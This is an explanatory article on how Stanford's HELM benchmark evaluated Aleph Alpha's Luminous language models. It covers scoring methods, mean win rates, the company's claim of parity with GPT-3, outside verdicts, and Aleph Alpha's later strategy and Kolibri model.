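# Aleph Alpha's Luminous models in Stanford's HELM benchmark

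## The Luminous models and how HELM scores a model

Luminous is a family of three large language models (programs that continue a given text) from the German company Aleph Alpha. In 2023 Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tested all three with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a framework that runs many developers' models through the same tests under the same conditions. HELM's leaderboards compared Luminous with models from OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 and others. Outsiders could compare these results with Aleph Alpha's February 2023 claim that its largest model was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.

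Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company trained its own language models and marketed them to European firms and public authorities as an alternative to American ones.

The three Luminous models differ mainly in size. Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks* lists Base at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Extended at 30 billion and Supreme at 70 billion. OpenAI's davinci, the original GPT-3, has 175 billion. Aleph Alpha trained all three Luminous models on a curated collection of text in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, using roughly 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Base and roughly 588 billion for Supreme. They are base models, which means they were trained to continue text and had no further training in following instructions. By February 2023, Aleph Alpha offered all three and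 had announced a larger model, luminous-world.

Customers used the models on Aleph Alpha's servers, either through a web page called the Playground or through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They could not download the models, so outside testers had to use the Playground or the API too, and someone had to pay for their requests.

### Why Stanford built HELM

In 2022 it was hard to say which of two language models was better, because their developers had rarely given them the same test. In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the November 2022 post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee counted 405 datasets across the major papers on language models. Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had none in common. The Stanford team knew of essentially no public results for some commercial models, including Cohere's largest.

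HELM's answer was to fill in the grid. The team took 30 models and 16 core "scenarios", HELM's word for a single test with its own prompts and scoring rule, and ran nearly every model on every scenario. Earlier work had covered 17.9% of the combinations; HELM brought that to 96%. On each core scenario the team aimed to measure seven things:

- accuracy
- calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
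- robustness to changes such as misspellings
- fairness, for example when the dialect of a question changes
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Another 26 scenarios probed narrower skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

HELM deliberately kept its prompts plain and used the same ones for every model. Bommasani and colleagues had found that prompting has a large effect on results, and that the best method varies by model and scenario. If each developer picks its own prompts, a difference in scores may come from the prompts.

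HELM's first round took 17 million calls to models, $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and almost 20,000 hours of GPU time for the open ones. A year later the same group published a smaller benchmark, HELM Lite, and renamed the original HELM Classic. HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's front page.

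HELM Lite measures capabilities only. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, explain what they cut and why. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because those scores had mostly moved together with accuracy. Calibration went, and so did perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts running text, because many newer APIs no longer revealed the probabilities that both require. A document-search scenario, MS MARCO, cost too much to run. Safety was to get a separate benchmark. The space this freed went partly to medicine, law and translation, which brought HELM Lite to ten scenarios:

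| Scenario | Task | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Questions about stories from books and film scripts | Short answer |
| NaturalQuestions, open book | Google search queries, with the relevant Wikipedia passage supplied | Short answer |
| NaturalQuestions, closed book | The same kind of query without the passage | Short answer |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Multiple choice |
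| MMLU | Exam questions, from 5 of 57 subjects | Multiple choice |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Short answer after written reasoning |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | Short answer after written reasoning |
| LegalBench | Legal interpretation, 5 of 162 tasks | Multiple choice |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | Multiple choice |
| WMT14 | Translation into English from Czech, German, French, Hindi and Russian | Sentence |

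Aleph Alpha trained Luminous in English and four other languages. Of those four, HELM includes only German and French, and only as source languages for translation.

### One question through HELM Lite

In HELM, an instance is a piece of input text with one or more reference answers. For example, an instance in the style of NaturalQuestions could be the question "Who composed the opera *Fidelio*?" with the reference answer "Ludwig van Beethoven". A scenario contains at most 1,000 instances.

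HELM first builds a few-shot prompt. It picks five other questions from the same scenario, writes each one out with its correct answer, and puts the *Fidelio* question at the end with the answer left blank. If the prompt is too long for the model, HELM uses as many solved examples as fit. A base model needs only these examples, since the most likely continuation of five questions with short answers is a sixth short answer. Chat models tend to reply at length, so for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 the Stanford team added an instruction to study the examples and copy their format. The Luminous prompts did not include this instruction.

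The prompt then goes to Aleph Alpha's servers, the model's continuation comes back, and a program scores it. The strictest rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't. For free-text answers that is harsh, and HELM Lite often relies on F1 instead, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer:

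F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Ludwig van Beethoven" and the model writes only "Beethoven", precision is 1 because its one word is in the reference. Recall is 1/3 because the reference has three words, and F1 is 0.50. If the model writes "It was written by Ludwig van Beethoven", recall is 1, but only three of its seven words are in the reference, so precision is 3/7 and F1 is 0.60. A human marker would accept both answers. Liang and colleagues concede that such metrics are imperfect and recommend reading the models' answers, which they published. But they consider a correct answer in the wrong format a real failure when another program has to use the output.

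HELM scores other scenarios differently. For GSM8K, it checks only the final number in the response. For translation, it uses BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words that the output shares with a reference translation. The Stanford team told readers to take BLEU-4 "with a grain of salt".

There is more than one way to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes what HELM calls the joint method, in which the prompt shows the question with all its options and the model has to write the letter A, B, C or D. HELM Classic also had a method that presented the options separately. Aleph Alpha's own tests compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers and took the highest, so the model never had to write a letter.

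A model's score on a scenario is its average over all instances. HELM Classic ran the evaluation three times, each with a different draw of solved examples, while HELM Lite runs it once. Liang and colleagues accept that a single run makes individual results noisier, but hope that the total over all scenarios stays stable.

### From scores to a mean win rate

That leaves ten scores per model, some in F1, some in exact match, one in BLEU. Averaging them would mix units. The Stanford team chose to report the mean win rate, the share of the other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over all scenarios. With S scenarios and M models:

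mean win rate = (1 ÷ S) × the sum, over all scenarios, of (number of models beaten ÷ (M − 1))

All scores in this small example are invented. The last column shows the mean win rates after a fifth model, E, is added and ranks first on both scenarios.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Mean win rate | Mean win rate with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
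| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Model A beats all three other models on Scenario 1 but only model D on Scenario 2, so its win rates are 1 and 1/3, and their mean is 0.67. When model E is added, A beats three of four models on Scenario 1 and one of four on Scenario 2, so its mean win rate falls to 0.50 even though its answers haven't changed.

Changing the competitors can even reverse the order of two models. If E is replaced by two weaker models that each score 0.75 on Scenario 1 and 0.20 on Scenario 2, A beats both of them on both scenarios, while B beats them only on Scenario 2. A now leads B by 0.80 to 0.70. A mean win rate therefore means little without the list of competitors, a drawback Liang and colleagues point out themselves.

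HELM Lite compared each Luminous model with many others, including two other Luminous models. Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, the project's release notes, lists 30 models in the first version, although the announcement names 31. The next two versions added Mistral Medium, Llama 3 and several others, and every addition changes the set of models used to calculate the older models' win rates.

The measure also ignores margins, so a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a large one. With 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points from the choice of questions alone, so some wins between models ranked next to each other will be luck. A software release in October 2024, ten months after HELM Lite came out, corrected how the program handled ties.

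### When Luminous entered HELM

Luminous was added to HELM later than the often-cited date of late 2022. HELM dates from November 2022, but the 30 models in the original study came from 12 organisations that did not include Aleph Alpha. Bommasani and colleagues list nine companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and Yandex), the research groups EleutherAI and BigScience, and Tsinghua University. They also thank the companies that gave them credits or access for the tests, and Aleph Alpha is not among them.

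Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the release notes kept by an index of open-source software, lists the Luminous models among the additions in version 0.2.0. This addition only allowed the software to send prompts to Aleph Alpha's API. Scores came in version 0.2.2, whose notes record "evaluation results for Cohere Command and Aleph Alpha Luminous". The version history at Ecosyste.ms dates 0.2.0 to 11 January 2023 and 0.2.2 to 31 March 2023.

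HELM Classic published Luminous scores almost nine months before HELM Lite existed and the month after Aleph Alpha released its own figures. For example, each of the three models has a score on BoolQ, a scenario of yes/no questions, averaged over three runs of 1,000 questions.

A model's appearance in a HELM list does not show that it was evaluated. A later version of HELM's web interface lists 103 models, including Luminous Base, Extended and Supreme, but also Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which the Stanford team said at launch it could not access. The software documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Models*, lists the three Luminous models with their sizes, which shows only that the software recognises them. The notes for version 0.5.0 list a multimodal Luminous model, which handles both images and text, as newly supported, but the results announced with that version do not include it.

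HELM Lite version 1.0.0 followed on 19 December 2023. In the announcement, the HELM team listed Luminous Base, Extended and Supreme among the models it had evaluated, and thanked Aleph Alpha for the API credits that paid for running them.

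## What HELM found for Luminous and its rivals

Version 1.0.0 of HELM Lite, from December 2023, ranked the three Luminous models against more than two dozen others. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed the instructions less well. Liang and colleagues also mention Google's PaLM 2, which they had expected to do well, and note that the Palmyra models from the company Writer and the Yi models from the Chinese developer 01.AI did better than their size suggested. They don't discuss the Luminous results.

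The HELM Lite announcement names the best model on six of the ten scenarios, and it is never a Luminous model. The announcement doesn't print the individual scores, which are on the leaderboard's website and in data files on a university server, with one file per scenario (Stanford NLP, 2024). *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses the same release to study how few questions a benchmark needs, but it doesn't reprint scores by model either. These publications therefore show that Luminous took part and did not lead on those six scenarios, but they don't give its rank, its mean win rate or any of its ten scores. They also don't give the HELM Lite scores of text-davinci-003, Cohere Command, AI21's Jurassic-2 Jumbo, Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

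The highest scores on each scale are easier to establish. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) gives the best HELM Lite scores as of 1 May 2025. The table lists them alongside the leaders that Liang and colleagues named in 2023.

| Scenario | Best model in v1.0.0 | Best model in May 2025 | Best score in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Yi (34B) | GPT-4o | 80.4 (F1) |
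| NaturalQuestions, open book | PaLM 2 (bison) | Amazon Nova Pro | 82.9 (F1) |
| NaturalQuestions, closed book | Llama 2 (70B) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 (F1) |
| OpenbookQA | not named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% |
| MMLU | not named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9% |
| MATH | not named | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | not named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% |
| LegalBench | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% |
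| MedQA | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 86.3% |
| WMT14 | Palmyra X V3 | Palmyra X V3 | 26.2 (BLEU-4) |

The record score on closed-book questions was 50, which would be poor on OpenbookQA. The top translation score was only 26.2, set by Palmyra X V3, and no later model had beaten it after more than 16 months.

The models in the 2023 column most relevant to Luminous are Llama 2 (70B) and Yi (34B), both base models that anyone can download. Llama 2 (70B), which has as many parameters as Supreme, beat GPT-4 at answering factual questions without a supporting passage. Yi, which has about half as many, led on questions about stories. Under HELM Lite's rules, a base model of Supreme's size, or a much smaller one, can evidently come first on a scenario.

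Guessing scores 25% on average on a test with four options, such as OpenbookQA or MMLU. Over 1,000 questions, most guessers would score between about 22% and 28%, so a two-point lead in that range means little. A model can also score below 25%, because any answer other than the correct letter scores zero. OLMo (7B), an open base model from early 2024, scored only 29.5% when Stanford CRFM ran the complete MMLU test on it.

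### Models of the same size

Two models with equal parameter counts may have had very different training. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) lists model sizes, amounts of training text and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). The compute figures follow a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The paper uses 560 billion tokens for Supreme, slightly below Aleph Alpha's own figure of 588 billion.

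The last column below gives scores from Stanford's 2024 MMLU leaderboard, which is separate from HELM Lite and covers all 57 MMLU subjects, while HELM Lite uses only five. The announcement of that leaderboard has no scores for Luminous.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous Base | 13 | 402 | 31 | – |
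| Luminous Extended | 30 | 460 | 83 | – |
| Luminous Supreme | 70 | 560 | 235 | – |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 7 | 2,000 | 84 | 45.8% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 13 | 2,000 | 156 | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 70 | 2,000 | 840 | 69.5% |

Meta trained Llama 2 (70B) with about 3.6 times as much compute as Luminous Supreme, nearly all of the difference coming from more text. Llama 2 (13B) used five times as much compute as Luminous Base. Llama 2 (7B) is closest in compute to Luminous Extended, which has more than four times as many parameters. If Supreme scored below Llama 2 (70B) on a scenario, its shorter training would be an obvious possible cause.

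Compute is a rough guide to performance because it doesn't account for the quality of the training text or improvements in how developers build and train models. Mistral 7B scored 56.6% on the same MMLU test, slightly above a Llama 2 model with nearly twice its parameters.

Within the Llama 2 family, the score rises by 24 points from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Luminous Supreme used 7.5 times as much compute as Base, so one would expect it to do better on most scenarios. Determining how much better requires the leaderboard's data, because the Llama 2 figures come from a different family trained on far more text.

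### How HELM's choices affect Luminous

Language is the most obvious handicap for Luminous. Nine of HELM Lite's ten scenarios are in English, and the tenth is translation into English from five languages, including German and French. If each language carries equal weight, German and French make up 4% of the benchmark. Some of the content is also American, since the medical questions come from the US licensing exam and one of the five MMLU subjects is US foreign policy.

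All this puts Luminous at a disadvantage against models trained mostly on English, because the non-English part of its training does little to raise its score. Luminous would not necessarily have won a German test, though. Its rivals were also trained on some German, and HELM Lite did not test any of the models on writing it.

The single draw of solved examples can raise or lower a model's score. It probably affects a base model more than a chat model, because a base model can infer the task only from the examples. The older HELM Classic used three draws, so its scores depended less on which examples were chosen. It also had far more questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which analyses the scores of 37 models in version 0.2.2, puts the total at 65,000 questions, compared with about 10,000 in HELM Lite.

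The smaller number of test questions is less of a worry. Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate a model's HELM Lite result to within about 2% on average from 100 carefully chosen questions per scenario, a tenth of the total. They also report the earlier study's main lesson, that HELM's results depend on having varied datasets and that it uses more questions than it needs. For Luminous, then, the choice of ten mostly English scenarios probably matters more than the choice of questions within them. Neither study establishes how much the solved examples matter in HELM Lite.

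Strict answer formats probably lower Luminous's scores compared with Aleph Alpha's own tests, in which the model never had to write out a letter, but they lower chat models' scores too. When Stanford CRFM compared its MMLU results with those that developers had reported, all eight closed models scored lower, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 open models, only Mistral 7B dropped by more than 0.2 points, and 13 gained. Part of the difference must come from developers choosing prompts that favor their own models, but some of it plainly comes from the answer format. Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until the Stanford team told it to answer with a single letter.

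So strictness may well have improved Luminous's position against chat models, even if it lowered Luminous's own score. The five solved examples would have helped too. Aleph Alpha found that such examples made an especially large difference on tasks that require an exact written answer. It also tried two ways of separating the examples in Supreme's prompts. Average accuracy barely changed (55.3% and 55.7%), although individual tasks moved by up to 5%. That test used probabilities rather than written answers, so it is only limited evidence that the choice of separator mattered little in HELM.

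Luminous is a base model, so it is at a disadvantage against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and Cohere Command, which are instruction-tuned. Their extra training taught them to work out what the user is asking for, which helps even when the prompt contains examples. This can't explain a gap between Luminous and Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, because HELM Lite tested those as base models too.

HELM Lite favours Luminous by not testing open-ended instructions or conversation, where a base model would struggle most. Liang and colleagues cite the missing instruction-following tests as a reason for caution, writing that "it's important to not over interpret these rankings", and add that results may differ by use case. A company that wanted to summarise German contracts would learn little from this leaderboard, and one that wanted an English chatbot might overestimate Luminous.

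Comparison with newer models lowers Luminous's rank in HELM Lite but does not affect its scores. Aleph Alpha was already selling all three Luminous models by February 2023, while most of the other models in HELM Lite came out during 2023. The list includes OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 but not davinci, the original GPT-3, so HELM Lite does not directly compare Supreme with the model that Aleph Alpha claimed it matched.

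Newer models may have had another advantage, since HELM publishes its test questions and a later model has had more chances to train on them. To show how much this could matter, Hasan and colleagues deliberately trained a model with 69 million parameters, about a thousandth of Supreme's size, on the MMLU test questions. It scored 89.7% on MMLU, above every model on the leaderboard, and under 3% on each of the other nine scenarios. The experiment was a worst case and gives no evidence that Llama 2 or any other rival of Luminous had trained on the answers. Luminous could also have trained on test questions, because several of the datasets were public before its release.

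### Luminous in later releases

Luminous seems to have stayed in HELM's results for some time. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which pools data from several benchmarks, lists all three Luminous models in its HELM data, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and AI21's Jamba 1.5, both from the summer of 2024. The paper does not identify which HELM release each model's results came from, so it does not show whether Luminous was in every later version of HELM Lite.

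If it was, its mean win rate will have fallen. The file with the GSM8K results grew from 48 kilobytes in version 1.0.0 to 121 kilobytes in version 1.9.0, which Stanford NLP dates to October 2024. That suggests the number of models grew from 30 to roughly 75. A hypothetical model that beats five of the 29 others on every scenario has a mean win rate of 0.17. If 45 new models are added and all beat it on every scenario, its rate drops to 0.07.

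The announcement of HELM's May 2024 MMLU leaderboard includes a table comparing HELM's scores with developers' own for 25 models. The table has no Luminous models, and it also omits text-davinci-003, Cohere Command and Jurassic-2 Jumbo. It covers only models with a developer's score to compare, so a model missing from it may still be on the leaderboard.

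## The company's parity claim and the dispute over competitiveness

Aleph Alpha released its own test results for Luminous in February 2023, about six weeks before HELM published its first Luminous scores. The company used lm-eval, the Evaluation Harness from the open research group EleutherAI. The harness's prompts and scoring rules differ from HELM's.

The main comparison covers 16 tasks. Eight test common sense, four test reading comprehension, two test factual recall, and the last two test logical inference and word meanings. On all but the recall tasks, Aleph Alpha scored the models by probability. In one example, the model gets two sentences explaining why a man noticed that a woman looked different, one citing her haircut and the other her bracelet. It scores a point if it gives the haircut sentence the higher probability. On the two recall tasks, the model had to write an answer that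 exactly matched an accepted one.

Aleph Alpha used lm-eval, which is open software, to test its own three models and OpenAI's davinci. For Meta's OPT and the BigScience research project's BLOOM, it used lm-eval scores that BigScience had already published. Aleph Alpha's *Performance Report Luminous* links to those scores. The company compared only lm-eval results because a different prompt or data split can change a score. No outsider had checked the figures for Luminous and davinci, but anyone with access to both companies' APIs could have repeated the test.

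| Model | Parameters (billions) | 16 tasks, no examples | 28 tasks, no examples | 16 tasks, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous Base | 13 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 50.3 |
| Luminous Extended | 30 | 51.1 | 45.7 | 53.1 |
| Luminous Supreme | 70 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| davinci | 175 | 53.7 | 48.7 | – |
| OPT | 175 | 52.2 | – | – |
| BLOOM | 176 | 49.3 | – | – |

The last column has no scores for competing models, so Supreme's 56.5 with five examples can't be compared with davinci's 53.7, which davinci scored without examples. Much of Supreme's gain came from one of the recall tasks, WebQuestions, where five solved examples raised its score from 7.8 to 28.1. On wsc, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the examples lowered Supreme's score from 57.7 to 44.2. Luminous Extended with five examples did almost as well as Supreme with none, and Aleph Alpha recommended that customers use Extended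 this way to save money.

### Parity with davinci

These figures support the claim that Supreme was about as good as davinci. On the 16 tasks, davinci leads by 0.3 points, but that lead depends on wsc, where it got about six more questions right than Supreme out of only about 100. Without wsc, Supreme would lead by 53.2 to 53.0.

Supreme leads by about half a point on the 28 tasks, and again a single task, mrpc, accounts for the lead. In mrpc, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, so random guessing would score about 50%. Supreme scored 65.4% and davinci 39.5%, probably because davinci tended to give the same answer whatever the question. Without mrpc, davinci would lead by 49.1 to 48.7.

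Counting task wins instead of averaging scores reverses both results. Supreme has a lower average than davinci on the 16 tasks but beats it on 9 of them, and has a higher average on the 28 tasks but beats it on only 13. HELM's mean win rate would also have put Supreme first among the four large models on the 16 tasks. With a tie counted as half a win, Supreme scores 0.68, davinci 0.60, OPT 0.51 and BLOOM 0.21. The differences between Supreme and davinci are small and change direction with the scoring method, so it is fair to call the two models tied.

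Some of that tie comes from tasks that neither model could do. Three of the 28 tasks are from ANLI, an inference dataset whose questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. Supreme scored between 33.7% and 36.1% on them, and davinci between 36.1% and 37.5%.

In its press release, the company claimed much more than a tie with davinci. In Aleph Alpha's *Luminous* (2023), it announced that a European model was for the first time "on par with the world's leading AI language models", and chief executive Jonas Andrulis said the team was "playing in the Champions League". The table doesn't support the claim of parity, because OpenAI had released better models since unveiling GPT-3 in May 2020, and Aleph Alpha tested none of them. The company was more careful in its technical report, where it claimed only "competitive accuracy results".

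Even in its technical report, Aleph Alpha overstated its results by writing that larger Luminous models did better on every type of task. In the report's own table for the 28 tasks, the classification average drops from 50.6 for Base to 44.6 for Extended, then rises to 56.1 for Supreme.

The press release also claimed "twice the efficiency at the same level of performance", because Supreme has 70 billion parameters and its rivals have about 175 billion. This claim is reasonable, even modest, for running the model, since computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters and Supreme therefore needs about 40% as much as davinci. However, the company published no measurements of speed or energy use, and a smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper for the customer.

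The saving in training compute was smaller. OpenAI trained davinci on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 315 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The same rule gives roughly 247 × 10²¹ for Supreme, based on Aleph Alpha's own figure of 588 billion tokens, or a little under four fifths of davinci's total.

### Why the report and HELM Lite can both be right

For HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues tested none of the three models that Aleph Alpha's report compared with Luminous. A model can match davinci and still score lower than most models released over the following three years.

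| | Aleph Alpha's report | HELM Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2023 | December 2023 |
| Who ran Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Stanford |
| Tasks | 16 or 28, mostly common sense, inference and reading | 10, including mathematics, law, medicine and translation |
| Solved examples | None when comparing with rivals | Five |
| Usual form of answer | The most probable of the given options | Text written by the model |
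| Rivals | davinci, BLOOM, OPT | About 27, including GPT-4, text-davinci-003, Cohere Command, Jurassic-2 and Llama 2 |
| Summary figure | Average accuracy | Mean win rate |

The choice of comparison models probably matters most. Aleph Alpha compared Luminous with davinci, BLOOM and OPT, which are also base models. But by 2023 customers could also buy instruction-tuned models, so a comparison with those would have been more useful to them. HELM Lite included several instruction-tuned models, but not Luminous Supreme Control, which Aleph Alpha had launched in the same month as its report and which was its closest equivalent to text-davinci-003.

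Aleph Alpha's evaluation and HELM Lite also use largely different tasks. Aleph Alpha's 28 tasks include no mathematics, and only one dataset, the elementary science questions of OpenbookQA, appears in both tests. On that dataset, Supreme scored 33.0% and davinci 33.6% in lm-eval, not far above guessing. lm-eval normally gives the model only the question, while HELM Lite also lists the answer options in the prompt, so even on this dataset a model's score in one test is a poor guide to its score in the other.

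For an outside comparison of Luminous with davinci one has to go back to HELM Classic, which tested both.

### Early verdicts

The Decoder's early article *A German AI startup just might have a GPT-4 competitor this year* accepts the parity claim, describing Supreme as the first European model at the level of GPT-3, but says it arrived more than two years late. OpenAI had opened access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Supreme became available in August 2022. In the meantime, the Israeli company AI21 had released Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with comparable results, and Google had presented PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that beat davinci on almost every benchmark.

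The Decoder was a little generous in reporting that Supreme exceeded davinci in one category, logical inference. That category consists of a single task in the 16-task comparison, and davinci leads by 45.4 to 44.9 across the nine inference tasks in the longer list. The Decoder also expected Aleph Alpha's next model, the 300-billion-parameter luminous-world, to compete directly with GPT-4. Aleph Alpha had announced the model for later in 2023.

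Durner, a software developer who tried Luminous, answered the suggestion that it performed like GPT-3 with "Not quite" in *Aleph Alpha*. Durner's main objection was that Luminous was much harder to use than OpenAI's models. Getting good results required testing different versions of a prompt against each other, a difficulty the company readily conceded. This is one developer's experience, without measurements, but it concerns something that lm-eval can't measure. The software supplies a finished prompt for every task, so its scores don't reflect how much work a user must do to find a good one.

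Durner also saw strengths in Luminous. Customers could run it on their own hardware, and Durner knew of no other self-hosted model that came closer to a usable GPT. The Playground displayed confidence values for parts of an answer, and the Explain function highlighted which parts of the prompt had contributed to it. Aleph Alpha kept prompts only in working memory and then discarded them, while OpenAI stored them for 30 days. Durner rated Luminous well above the open models then advertised as nearly as good as GPT-3.

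The company emphasized similar strengths. Andrulis called Luminous a step towards "Europe's technological sovereignty", meaning that European institutions would not have to depend on American suppliers. Aleph Alpha pointed to Lumi, an assistant it had built for the city of Heidelberg in October 2022, which answered residents' questions using only the city's data and gave a source for every statement. A ministry might reasonably choose such a system over a stronger American model, but that doesn't make Luminous as strong. The press release mixed these reasons for choosing Luminous with the claim that it matched American models.

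### The change of strategy in 2024

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million in new funding. Less than a year later it stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta. Its new main product was PhariaAI, software that helps companies and authorities use AI models, including those of competitors. The company still developed models, but smaller ones. Alongside PhariaAI, it released two 7-billion-parameter models and their training code for non-commercial research and education.

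Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, described Aleph Alpha as having fallen behind. People close to the company complained of slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. While the French company Mistral released several new models, Luminous "languished without any notable updates". Aleph Alpha had projected sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made slightly less than €1 million. Its funding was also less than it looked, because only €110 million was equity. Another €300 million was a research grant spread over ten years, and revenue guarantees from investors made up the rest.

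Andrulis largely agreed with the criticism of the company's speed, saying that as a founder he of course thought it should move faster. On strategy, he argued that the market had changed: "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model." He blamed the cost of computing and the concentration of the industry, and said that Aleph Alpha was ahead of its rivals in finding ways to make money. It had 30 to 40 customers, nearly all of its business was in Germany, and he expected to beat the year's sales targets. Ludwig Ensthaler, the company's first investor, told Bergen that Aleph Alpha was the best placed to meet German data protection rules, though he also thought the press had overpraised it.

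The critics and the company were partly talking about different things. Neither weak sales nor good data protection proves how capable a model is. Perhaps the most telling detail in Bergen's account is that Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, adopted the company's new system for its civil servants and ran one part on Aleph Alpha's model and another on Mistral's.

### HELM and the Transparency Index

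Neither side seems to have cited HELM, although it was the obvious outside evidence. HELM had no Luminous scores when The Decoder wrote about the parity claim. By 2024 it had two sets, but the dispute had shifted to sales and strategy.

Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, had been unable to find the model and wondered "whether Luminous was ever a functioning LLM at all". Luminous did function in 2023, when the Stanford team sent thousands of HELM test questions to Aleph Alpha's servers and scored the answers. Durner had also used the models. Dingemanse also raised the possibility that Luminous was another provider's model under a new name, but offered no evidence for it. HELM can't rule this out because the testers saw only the API's output.

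Dingemanse did mention another Stanford project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had listed Luminous near the top. The index comes from the same research centre as HELM, but it measures disclosure, not model performance. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) rates developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal, for example about their training data, computing resources and evaluations. For the May 2024 edition, the team asked 19 developers to report on their own practices. Fourteen agreed, including Aleph Alpha. The average score was 58 out of 100, and the highest was 85.

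A developer can therefore score well with a mediocre model by disclosing how it built and tested the model. Dingemanse, who presumed that the ranking was based on documentation from the company's website, objected that the Luminous model was "certainly not a transparent one". Developers earn credit on the index for disclosing information about a model, whereas Dingemanse was looking for a model that people could download and inspect.

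### Cohere and Kolibri

On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine with Cohere, the Canadian company whose Command models had competed with Luminous in HELM Lite. According to Underside's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce a transatlantic sovereign AI alliance* (2026), the plan needed shareholder and regulatory approval, and companies of the Schwarz Group, a German retail business, committed €500 million in financing. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha* describes an all-share acquisition that would leave Cohere's shareholders with about 90% of a business worth roughly $20 billion. The two companies aimed to serve governments and regulated industries, which Aleph Alpha had marketed sovereignty to since Luminous.

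Aleph Alpha also returned to larger models. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri, a German and English model that anyone can download and use commercially. According to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026), the model has 78 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion for each token, because it passes each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Aleph Alpha trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, some 40 times as many as Supreme. Because so few parameters are active at once, the training compute was only about twice Supreme's by the same rule of thumb.

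More than a fifth of the training text was German, and training took place in Germany and Finland. The company's idea of sovereignty still allows the use of foreign models. It used a Google model to rephrase English web text for the training data, and Qwen, a Chinese model, to label data for its quality filters.

As in 2023, the published scores come from the company. Kumar reports that Kolibri beat every model of its size that Aleph Alpha compared it with, in both languages. No independent scores seem to have appeared yet. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that it was not the best-performing open reasoning model, but named its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency as arguments in its favour. LLM Reference's *Aleph Alpha* dates an updated version, Kolibri 1.1, to 23 November. HELM had gone into maintenance mode four months before Kolibri's first release, so its leaderboards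 are unlikely to settle the question. But outsiders can download Kolibri and test it on their own machines.
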